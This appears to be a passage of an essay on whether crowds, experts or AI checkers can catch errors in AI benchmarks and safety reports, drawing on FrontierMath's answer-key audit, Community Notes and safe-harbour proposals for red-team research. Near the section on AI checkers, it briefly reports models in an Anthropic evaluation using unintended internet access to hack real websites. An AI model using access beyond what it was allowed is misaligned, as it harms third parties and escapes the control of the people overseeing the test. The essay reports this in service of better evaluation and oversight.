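FrontierMath had this issue on a large scale. Its problems are original, and most take a specialist hours or days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Before the 2026 audit, the benchmark had 350 problems, and Epoch has made only 12 public.

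Outsiders could inspect many other parts of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* provides the exact instructions that models receive, the limits they work under, the code for running the test, and logs for the public problems. A reader could have used these to find a fault in the method, but the faults were in the problems and their answers.

Epoch's early estimates of the error rate were low and slightly inconsistent. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the test, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. It described this rate as comparable with other major benchmarks and said Epoch was expanding a scheme that paid people for finding errors. In October 2025 Epoch gave the original estimate as 7%, but the announcement is the better source for what Epoch told readers at the time, so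 the first public figure was about 5%. By October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and it assumed 10% to be cautious.

In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the problems, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. It corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, which is six times the higher of the early estimates.

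Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while their order stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Because the bad problems had held all the models back, anyone who had used FrontierMath to decide which of two models was better at mathematics had probably decided correctly, but the earlier scores had understated how good the models were.

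Epoch was among them. In October 2025 it found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%, had been solved by at least one model. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% even with repeated attempts. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were too hard for the models of the day. The audit later found fault with 43% of the problems in those tiers, so some that looked too hard probably had wrong answers on file.

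Faulty answer keys also matter in safety tests, because developers often compare a model's score with a fixed threshold. In a test of dangerous abilities, a faulty key would make a model look less capable than it is, and the error would not be visible in the ranking of models.

Readers would probably have caught some of the errors if Epoch had published everything. Mathematicians like to point out mistakes, and a few hundred unusual problems would have drawn attention. But Epoch's second reviewers had full access in 2024, and unless their sample was tiny, they must have missed most of the errors in it. (Epoch added problems after that first estimate, so the comparison isn't exact.) OpenAI could also see all the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to most of them, yet the errors lasted until 2026. Checking that a solution looks plausible is much quicker than solving the problem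 afresh, but it catches far fewer errors.

Better models seem to have changed this. When FrontierMath came out, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the answer key meant very little. Once models could solve most of the test, a disagreement was a reason to recheck the problem. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch had already found faults in two problems this way while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and had to raise the scores of several models. The 2026 review did something similar for the whole test. It suggests that the knowledge needed for the first step is becoming easier to get, as long as someone can see the problems.

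### Reasons for withholding test items

The usual reason for keeping test items private is that models may train on them, since developers collect much of their training data from the web. Anthropic devoted a section of the Mythos Preview card to this problem, covering SWE-bench among other tests. The problem is serious because only the developer can search its training data, so outsiders can't easily tell when it has happened. Publishing the items makes wrong answers easier to see but also makes memorised answers harder to rule out.

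Epoch also used secrecy to compare OpenAI's models on material the company had and material it didn't, by withholding some FrontierMath solutions and some entire Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. On Tier 4 the result went the other way, with 25% on material OpenAI had and 55% on material it lacked. Epoch reported that neither difference was statistically significant. The check isn't very sensitive, though. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, the gap there would have had to reach roughly 15 points to be significant.

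It makes sense to keep a test private while it's in use, because models might be trained on its questions, but that reason is weak once models have mastered the test. The same commenter on the FrontierMath post suggested publishing problems once all the leading models could solve them, and suspected that OpenAI's exclusive deal ruled this out. OpenAI does own 300 of the questions. Ownership may explain why a test stays private, but it doesn't help people who rely on the scores.

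It's also a poor reason to withhold every item. Suppose Epoch had picked 12 problems at random in 2024, published them with their solutions, and retired them from the test. With 42% of problems faulty, about five of the 12 would have been wrong, and the chance of all 12 being sound is less than one in 500. Mathematicians who checked them carefully would have learned that the 5% estimate was far too low, and Epoch would have given up less than 4% of its test. The 12 problems that Epoch did publish can't be used this way, because it chose the early ones as representative examples and would naturally have avoided any that looked doubtful.

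Some subjects can be tested without a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems are public, and nobody had answers that could leak. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The remaining risk is that a problem's Lean translation may be wrong. Epoch used AI to translate 18 of the 68 and acknowledged that there might be errors, but any reader who knows Lean can compare the translations with the originals.

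Tests of hazardous knowledge, such as those that measure whether a model can help with steps towards a biological weapon, are a harder case. A good question identifies a step that matters, and its reference answer explains how to do it. Publishing such items could help the people the test is meant to guard against. Unlike the risk that models will be trained on the test, this danger remains after the developer stops using it. A developer can't release a random sample either, since even a few items might be harmful. OpenAI's Bio-Probe test is an easier case, because OpenAI could release its unpublished laboratory results once the test was no longer in use.

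A developer could still publish some details of a hazardous test without helping an attacker, including the number of questions and runs, the qualifications of the people who wrote the answers, and the share of answers that a second expert disputed. Readers could use these details to judge how much weight a score can bear, but they couldn't find a wrong answer in the key. To find such errors, the developer would need a chosen reviewer with the right expertise and enough time to work out the answers independently.

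## Will enough people check?

An error that outsiders could see will still survive if none of them looks in the right place. According to Rosen's slogan about eyeballs, whether someone finds it depends on how many people check. Suppose n people check independently, each with probability p of finding a particular error. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This approaches certainty as n grows, so the slogan holds for a big enough crowd.

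The crowd may have to be very big. If a system card with one false claim has 1,000 readers and 1% of them check it, which is about the share of regular contributors that Rosen expected on a website, it gets ten checkers. Most of them will be looking at other claims or won't know enough to doubt the false one, so assume each has a 2% chance of finding the error. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. Getting to 95% would take about 150 checkers, or 15,000 readers. Far fewer would be needed if they were better at checking, since ten people with a 20% chance each would find the error 89% of the time.

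The formula also assumes that checkers miss errors for unrelated reasons, but people who trained in the same field and use the same tools tend to miss the same things. Suppose 90% of errors are ones that nobody in the crowd would recognise, and each checker has a 20% chance of finding each of the others. The average checker still finds 2% of all errors, but extra checkers soon add little because the crowd can't find more than 10%.

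| Checkers | Chance of finding an error if checkers are independent | Chance if nobody can recognise nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 150 | 95% | 10% |

Adding more readers of the same kind can't raise the figures in the last column past 10%, but adding a few of a different kind could. Similarly, one typewriter expert could judge the CBS memos better than hundreds of bloggers.

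### Linus's law

Eric Raymond, a programmer who championed open-source software, gave the claim its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, where he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Meneely quotes a fuller and more careful version in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011). In that version, if the base of testers and co-developers is large enough, someone will quickly understand "almost every problem".

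The people in Raymond's crowd run the program, so when it crashes they find a bug without looking for one. But a program with a security flaw can work normally until somebody with the right skills goes looking. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan found signs of this difference in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Their 2015 abstract, in RIT's *Publications*, covers 374,686 bugs and 703 security flaws, which were only weakly associated. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most security flaws. Errors in a system card are more like security flaws, since a wrong refusal rate doesn't make anything crash.

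*Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) tested Linus's law on the kernel, or core, of a version of Linux sold by Red Hat, to see whether more developers made the code safer or became "too many cooks in the kitchen". The study used records of who changed each file to measure how developers worked together, and compared this with the kernel's known security flaws. Meneely's dissertation covered the same kernel and two other open-source projects. In these projects, files that six or more developers had changed were more likely to have a security flaw discovered after release.

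That result doesn't refute Raymond, because anyone who edits a file can add a flaw as well as find one, and complicated files probably attract both more editors and more flaws. Meneely and seven colleagues ran a better test in 2014 by counting the people who reviewed code. Across 159,254 reviews in Chromium, files with more reviewers were again more likely to have a security flaw that the reviewers had missed, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Developers may have asked for more reviewers on risky files. But files were less likely to have a flaw when their reviewers had previously worked on fixing flaws, so a higher p in the formula was associated with safer code.

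Heartbleed is the usual counterexample to Linus's law. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for about two years when the flaw was discovered in 2014. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later asked why such flaws had lasted if Linus's law was true. He answered that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", as quoted in Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. After Heartbleed, the foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund important open-source software.

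OpenSSL had a huge number of users, but very few of them had a reason to read its code. Heavy use may even have discouraged checking, if each company assumed another had already checked. A system card that journalists, investors and officials all quote could go unchecked for the same reason.

### Assignment Zero

Rosen ran his own test of volunteers in 2007. Assignment Zero, a project by NewAssignment.Net and Wired, asked the public to investigate crowdsourcing, which means giving a job to a large, undefined group of people through an open call. Jeff Howe, the Wired writer who coined the word, was one of the editors. The organizers hoped to produce 80 feature articles.

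Recruiting was easy. Newsonomics' *Assignment Zero Takes Journalism Back to the Lab* quotes Rosen saying he had expected 250 people. The project launched on 13 March, and more than 800 had joined by the end of the month, according to Rosen (2007), in *Assignment Zero Has Birthing Pains with 800 Volunteers*. But only 10% to 20% of them, or roughly 80 to 160 people, had filled in their whole profile, which Rosen took as one sign of seriousness.

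Keeping volunteers was much harder. Howe recalled in *The Search for True North* that six weeks after the launch, most of the project's topic pages were "ghost towns". Volunteers had sent earnest emails and got no reply because the project had too few organisers. The editors had also assumed that amateurs would want to write long features, but hardly anyone did. They scrapped most of the features and asked volunteers to conduct interviews instead, letting them choose whom to interview.

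That worked better. The news report *Assignment Zero learns from 'flawed mechanics' of crowdsourcing project* (2007) reported over 900 contributors, 18 editors and 80 finished interviews. Howe judged about 60 of them good enough for a national magazine. He also acknowledged that the project had fallen far short of its original aim, and later concluded that crowdsourcing was "a spice, not a main ingredient" in journalism.

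Howe credited the good interviews to volunteers who had picked subjects they knew and cared about. If an AI developer let outsiders choose which claims to check, it would probably get better checks, but some claims might attract nobody. Off the Bus, a Huffington Post project, built a network of 12,000 volunteers to cover the 2008 US election. Howe doubted that anyone could assemble such a crowd for an equally important but duller subject, such as the nutritional content of school lunches. Most of a system card is also duller than a presidential election, so few people may volunteer to check it.

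Assignment Zero is weaker evidence about fact-checking itself. In his progress report, Rosen listed verification among the problems he would have to solve once the reporting came in.

### The MPs' expenses

The Guardian's review of British MPs' expenses was closer to checking, since the volunteers were reading documents written by others. In 2009 the Daily Telegraph had obtained the MPs' expense files and was publishing a series of damaging stories. When an official version of the files came out in June, the Guardian put it online and asked readers to go through it page by page. They could mark a page as dull or interesting, or flag it for investigation.

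Participation was high at first. *How the Guardian parlayed a rival's scoop into its own journalistic triumph* (Contrarian, 2009) quotes a report that 56% of visitors took part and that they reviewed 170,000 documents in the first 80 hours. But the work was never finished. *Abort?* (Belam, 2011) records the site's counter in March 2011, when 27,697 people had reviewed 223,425 of 458,832 pages, or 49%. If both counts use the same unit, about three-quarters of the reviewing in those 21 months took place in the first 80 hours.

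The work was also spread very unevenly. The average participant reviewed about eight pages, but Simon Rogers of the Guardian told Bouchart in *Crowdsourcing Data at the Guardian Datablog* that one person had reviewed 30,000. Rogers thought such projects relied on "obsessives". A project that depends on a few such people can lose much of its checking when one of them stops.

Guardian staff disagreed about whether the project had succeeded. Belam wrote that in one way it was a failure, because the crowd never finished the documents. The reporter Paul Lewis replied that the aim was to find stories, and for that purpose half the pages might be plenty. Rogers agreed that it had produced good stories, but said the Guardian couldn't confidently use the numbers readers had typed in. Belam's standard matters more for someone checking a safety report, because a serious error could be on any page that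 nobody has read.

More readers would not have uncovered the biggest stories, because officials had blacked out too much of the files the crowd was reading, while the Telegraph had uncensored copies. Belam (2010) admitted in *Whatever Paul Waugh thinks* that the crowd could never have discovered the most famous claim, which was for a duck house.

The Guardian tried again that December with a new release of about 30,000 pages, and this time the crowd reviewed every page. The smaller number of pages helped, but Willison, who helped build both versions, described several other changes in *Crowdsourced document analysis and MP expenses* (2009). Readers now worked on small assignments, such as the pages of one group of MPs, and could see their progress. They no longer had to type in figures. Editors showed the best finds on the front page and credited the readers who found them.

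Willison also found that the first version felt lonely. The team had hidden each reader's marks from the others to avoid biasing them, as the formula's assumption of independence requires, but the site seemed deserted even when hundreds of people were using it. The second version had tables of the most active reviewers. Such tables show people that others are working without showing them what the others think.

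A bug in the second version wasted much of its readers' effort. When the only pages left in an assignment were four that didn't exist, the software sent every reader to the same page instead. That page received well over a thousand reviews. Something similar can happen without a bug when a new system card comes out and everyone reads the summary table.

### Rosen's grades

In a June 2011 talk, published as PressThink's *From “write us a post” to “fill out this form”* (2011), Rosen gave pro-am journalism a C-minus overall. His grades for each type of work were one man's impressions, but they follow a pattern. Eyewitness photographs and video, where the amateur only has to be there, got A grades. Helping to sift through documents, as at the Guardian, got a B-minus. Reporting that drew on what readers knew got a D. Pro-am fact-checking networks got an F, as did cooperation between specialist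 bloggers and the reporters who covered their subjects.

Rosen gave four reasons for the low grades. Organisers designed projects for the 1% of users who would become regular contributors, and were then disappointed when so few took part. They didn't know enough about what motivated volunteers or what to offer them in return. They made it too hard to join in, so Rosen wanted to replace requests for articles with simple forms. Most professional journalists also lacked the time, patience or motivation to work on these projects.

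The Guardian's figures support his point about ease. When the task was to look at a page and press a button, 56% of visitors did it, many times the share the 1% rule would suggest. But those visitors had come to the site to look at expenses during a national scandal. Making the task easy also has a drawback when the work needs judgement, because a reader can tell in seconds that a receipt looks odd but can't tell that quickly that an evaluation measures the wrong thing.

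Rosen's best example of wasted knowledge was the American mortgage crisis. He said estate agents, loan officers and home buyers had known for a year or two before the 2008 crash that something was badly wrong, and together knew far more than the financial press. The information was available, but nobody had collected it. Hindsight makes the problem look easier to spot than it was, since plenty of people in the same jobs thought the market was sound. Still, n was large and p was high, and the warning didn't get through because the people who had noticed weren't trying to correct anything.

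Later events gave Rosen little reason to raise the grades. CJR interviewed him in December 2025 and argued in its introduction that the web had become a means of surveillance and advertising, and that its users were turning back into a passive audience. It cited a Financial Times analysis which found that people on social media were interacting less with one another. A passive audience is a problem for any plan that depends on a general crowd, but it matters less for AI evaluations, where specialists are the people most likely to find an error.

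### Who reads a 186-page risk report?

A small group of specialists can do better than a large crowd. If five of them each have a 30% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one does is 83%. This assumes each has time to check the whole document. If each can examine only a fifth of it closely, each one's chance drops to 6%, and the chance that at least one finds the error drops to 27%.

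Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, so reading it at three minutes a page would take more than nine hours, before any checking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worked through its argument claim by claim, found it "a rough one to fully get through", and apologised in advance for any mistakes of interpretation. The review disputes several of Anthropic's claims, including the claim that its list of eight ways a model could cause disaster is sufficient. But Mowshowitz found many of the later arguments hard for an outsider to evaluate, especially those for the claim that widespread hidden misbehaviour is very unlikely. Even a diligent reader might have almost no chance of finding an error in those arguments.

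No appointed reviewer had done the missing checks either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to ask for an external review of the report. Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't asked for one, and urged it to do so next time.

Most people who could do this work have other things to do with nine hours. A researcher who finds a serious error can write about it and may become known for it, but one who spends a week on a report and finds nothing has very little to publish, even though the result is useful. Suppose a claim has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If a specialist with an even chance of spotting the error finds nothing, the chance that the claim is wrong falls to one in five. If a reader with only a 2% chance of spotting it finds nothing, the chance that the claim is wrong stays at about 33%. A developer that wants to know whether a lack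 of reported errors is evidence that a report is sound therefore needs careful checkers to say when they find nothing and to describe what they looked at.

Schemes that pay only for errors, as Epoch's did for FrontierMath, don't reward checks that find none. The Guardian's second site came closer to rewarding such checks. Its front page credited the people who had found something, but its tables of top reviewers also gave credit for going through dull pages.

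Hoping for a career could affect what people check. One reader of Rosen's 2011 talk, who had spent a year working with amateur journalists, commented that the few who delivered were aspiring professionals or professionals who couldn't find enough work. If AI is similar, many volunteer checkers will want a job in the field, and the developers are among its most attractive employers. These volunteers needn't be timid, since a sharp public correction also shows employers their skill. But they could look for subtle technical mistakes and avoid asking whether the company should have released the model.

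It is hard to say how many outside researchers rely on developers for jobs or grants, but nearly all who test closed models rely on them for access, because they need an account to use the model. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but applicants without connections might never hear back, and there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. These observations came from informal conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that this sample left out anyone whom the obstacles had put off altogether, so it may well understate the problem.

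### Legal risk and the safe-harbour proposal

Checking the arithmetic in a system card carries very little legal risk. The risk falls mainly on people who test a model by trying to make it misbehave, because developers' terms of service often forbid this. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing work. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars.

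Companies could also sue researchers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted material. How these laws apply to an attack on an AI model is complicated, which may deter researchers who don't have a lawyer.

Fear of suspension affects what people check as well as how many check. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers might pick milder subjects to avoid trouble, such as testing text when offensive images were the bigger worry. If everyone avoids the same subjects, errors could be missed where they would do the most harm. Researchers had also concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's widely used models. A developer whose models are harder to test may get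 fewer objections for that reason alone.

The paper proposed that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was that a company would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules could require researchers to protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a fixed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, was that the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

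One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people had done, so anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose it. That works better for lawsuits, which come afterwards, than for account suspensions, because a company that sees somebody asking its model for malware has to decide at once whether to cut them off. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would bring back a selection process, and a university doing the selecting might turn away an independent blogger as readily as a company would.

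Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the paper still described the limits as unclear. At that time Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours only for traditional security research, such as work on unauthorised account access, and both kept the final say on who was acting in good faith. The proposal is not binding, so what a researcher may safely do depends on each company's current terms.

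A safe harbour removes one deterrent to checking, but checkers still have to find the nine hours. It also doesn't protect them from criminal charges, a risk Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to address.

### What AI checkers change

AI models can do much of the checking that people lack time for. A model will read all 186 pages, including the appendices, and can compare every figure in the text with those in the tables. The reader who had Claude Opus 4.6 look through the charts in the Mythos Preview card gave it a chore that few people would do unpaid. Anyone with a subscription can now do the same for each new system card on the day it appears. A shortage of labour is no longer much of an excuse for missing errors that a careful reader could find in the document itself.

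But a hundred runs of one model share the same training, so an error that the model doesn't recognise on the first run will probably get past most of the others. Running several developers' models should help, though they learn from much of the same public text and may miss some of the same errors. The problem is worse when the checker comes from the company that wrote the report. Anthropic's August risk report included a review by Claude, which according to Mowshowitz raised at least one real concern, about the company training on the same things it measures. That's to Anthropic's credit, but readers can't tell which concerns a model with different training would have added.

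AI checkers also leave outsiders dependent on developers. The strongest models belong to the companies whose reports most need checking, and a researcher who uses one to look for flaws in another of the same company's products could lose both accounts. Open models avoid this problem but are somewhat less capable.

Making records easy to read also doesn't ensure that anyone will read them. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic already monitored some of its records automatically, but it discovered the problem only when the events at OpenAI led it to do a large review of past tests.

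Where people do use AI checkers, the shortage shifts from people who look for errors to people who verify them. One person with a good model could send a developer 200 possible errors in an evening, and someone at the company would then have to work out which were real.

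## Can valid objections be told from false alarms?

A developer that receives 200 possible errors in an evening has to find out which are real. It could put each one to a vote of outside checkers or give it to an expert. A vote is cheaper, and under the right conditions it can be more accurate than any single voter.

### When a majority beats its members

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet set out in 1785, applies to questions with two possible answers, such as "this objection is valid" and "this objection is a false alarm". It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly and that voters make their mistakes independently. If the voters are also equally accurate, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as more voters join.

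If three checkers are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 72% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right, 0.65³, plus the probability that exactly two are, 3 × 0.65² × 0.35. The same calculation for larger groups gives the figures below.

| Checkers | Majority is right if each is right 65% of the time | Majority is right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
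| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 3 | 72% | 43% |
| 11 | 85% | 37% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 16% |

If each voter is right slightly less than half the time, adding more voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This can easily happen with technical claims, because a mistaken belief may be more common than the correct one. Most bloggers who argued about the raised "th" in the CBS memos had probably never used a typewriter that could print one.

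Even a usually accurate majority vote can accept many false alarms if valid objections are rare. Suppose 20 of the developer's 200 objections are valid. A panel of 11 whose majority is right 85% of the time will accept 17 of those 20, but also 27 of the 180 false alarms, so more than half of the objections it accepts will be wrong.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary people could do the work of professional fact-checkers. Three professionals researched 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for fact-checking. 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 of the articles. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups of these recruits,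 with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans in each group.

The average rating from a group of fewer than 20 lay raters correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with one another (roughly 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Naming the article's publisher helped the lay raters slightly. Looking at evidence before rating can also help, according to *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021).

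A correlation of 0.6 means that the professionals disagreed quite often, so the crowd was matching an imperfect standard. The task also suited lay people, since someone who follows the news can often tell that a headline is implausible. Hardly anyone can tell from a one-sentence summary whether a chemistry question has the wrong reference answer. There's no reason to expect the average person to beat a coin toss on questions like that, so the theorem gives no reason to ask a larger number of people.

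### How Community Notes weighs votes

Community Notes is the largest working system for sorting crowd corrections. Volunteers on X write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The company described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the program's original name. Meta adopted the algorithm in 2025.

A simple majority vote would let whichever political side had more raters decide which notes appear. X instead tries to work out why people gave the ratings they did. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core model, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

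predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The actual ratings are 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The term μ is the average across all ratings, and i_u is how generous this user usually is. The user's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms.

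The software infers people's viewpoints from their ratings. Every hour it searches for the viewpoint and helpfulness values that best fit 1.5 million users' ratings of about three million notes, so people who tend to agree with each other end up with similar viewpoints. It penalises large values, and penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. When either could explain a note's support, the software therefore attributes most of the support to viewpoint. To appear publicly, a note must have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some other tests.

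A simplified example shows why a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Suppose users on one side have viewpoint +1, users on the other have −1, and all of them rate an average note 0.4.

| Who rates the note | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) | Can it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides rate it 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes, with enough ratings |
| One side rates it 1, the other 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
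| One side rates it 1, the other doesn't rate it | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |

Every rating in the last row is favourable, but the note fails because the software can attribute those ratings to viewpoint. It divides the 0.6 of extra support five to one, in line with the penalties.

The penalty on helpfulness also means a note needs a minimum number of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no support for the note, so a note with the full 0.6 of support from both sides would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

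### What Community Notes gets right and what it misses

The notes that appear are usually accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. *Community Notes* (2025) says only that helpful notes tend to be accurate "at least in some domains".

Most notes never appear. Laprevotte puts the share that do at about 9% on X and 6% at Meta. Notes on X become visible 26 hours after the post on average, and earlier studies found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by then. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the proportion of notes rated helpful had generally fallen since May 2024. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a note can also disappear after being shown, because the software keeps recalculating as new ratings arrive.

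Many of the notes that Community Notes doesn't show are probably helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated notes, where the researchers knew which ones were helpful. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations that varied the raters' biases, it suppressed more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition.

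Real notes often stall because people stop rating them. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that failed only on helpfulness and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among those at least 180 days old, 69% received no ratings from qualified users after the third day. Laprevotte also tested a looser rule, which publishes a note if its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. The rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X published over about nine months, but it would also have left out some that X did publish. A sample of raters graded the added notes about as highly as the ones left out.

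X hides many good notes in order to show few bad ones. That makes sense for a platform that puts notes in front of millions of people, but a developer looking for errors in a safety report should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer valid objections. Investigating a false alarm takes some staff time, while ignoring a valid objection could leave a dangerous mistake in the report. The developer also shouldn't treat a lack of votes as a rejection, and X accurately labels notes with too few votes "Needs More Ratings".

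The bridging idea might still help with disputes that no test can settle, such as whether Anthropic was right to raise a risk estimate from "very low" to "low". If people who usually disagree about AI risk all found the same fault in the company's reasoning, that would be more informative than 500 complaints from its regular critics. But the software needs a long record of ratings to work out who usually disagrees with whom, and a 186-page risk report might have only a few dozen serious readers.

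### The wrong suspects in Boston

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. Users of Reddit, a site where people vote posts up or down, searched photographs of the crowd for anyone whose backpack could have held a bomb, and picked out several innocent spectators. On 18 April the FBI released pictures of two suspects. Some users thought one of them looked like a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. That night a rumour spread that the police had named the student on their radio, and several journalists repeated it. By morning the police had identified the suspects as two brothers who had no connection with him. Reddit later apologised to the student's family, who had received hostile messages while they were still searching for him.

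The crowd did not meet the condition of independence. People could see which suspects were already popular before they made up their own minds, and upvotes moved those suspects to the top of the page, where more people saw them. When journalists repeated the rumour about the police radio, users took that as confirmation, but the journalists had got it from the same source, so the number of people repeating it did not make it more likely to be true.

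The users weren't good at the task either. They had to pick a bomber out of a crowd of thousands rather than choose between two answers, so any single guess was very likely to be wrong, and the FBI had video that the public hadn't seen. Copying each other then concentrated their guesses on a few people. If they had guessed independently, their wrong guesses would have been scattered over hundreds of spectators and none would have looked convincing.

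Similarly, if a well-known blogger criticises an AI developer's system card and 300 people repeat the criticism, the developer has received one objection, and the repetition isn't evidence that it's valid. The Guardian could hide its readers' marks from one another, but nobody can do that on an open blog or social network.

### When one expert should outweigh the majority

Voting is most useful when nobody can show the others the answer, but many objections to AI evaluations can be demonstrated. If 50 people had voted that SWE-bench Verified was sound, their votes would have stopped mattering once one of them found a loophole that Meta's researchers reported. The reader who spotted the mislabelled Mythos chart didn't need supporters either. Majorities can also be wrong. FrontierMath's faulty answers had got past second reviewers, so a vote among the people who had checked those answers would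 have kept many of them.

Other objections take longer to verify because they depend on specialist knowledge. A dispute over Humanity's Last Exam shows that experts can disagree even about the number of errors. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects, with contributions from specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, used human reviewers and AI to audit the biology and chemistry questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading.

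One of the disputed questions asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002. Its answer was oganesson, an artificial element that laboratories have made only a few atoms of. FutureHouse objected that chemists don't expect oganesson to be a gas or to be unreactive. A vote wouldn't help much here, because people who agreed on the chemistry could still disagree about whether the question was fair.

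Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) replied in the appendix to *Humanity's Last Exam*, acknowledging that the original reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Their later review found that experts disputed 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Most of the gap between the two sides' estimates therefore seems to come from the rule for counting objections.

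That rule can greatly affect the results. Suppose three experts review each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of the sound questions and catches 60% of the faulty ones. If one objection is enough, the panel catches 94% of the faulty questions but also rejects 14% of the sound ones. If two experts have to agree, it rejects fewer than 1% of the sound questions but catches only 65% of the faulty ones. When an audit reports a single error rate, readers need to know which rule it used.

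Researchers at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, later reviewed the entire exam using a different approach from either side (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several AI models tried the question up to eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision after considering both. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The researchers put the remaining 689, or 28%, in a public "uncertain" set and noted why each was in doubt and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

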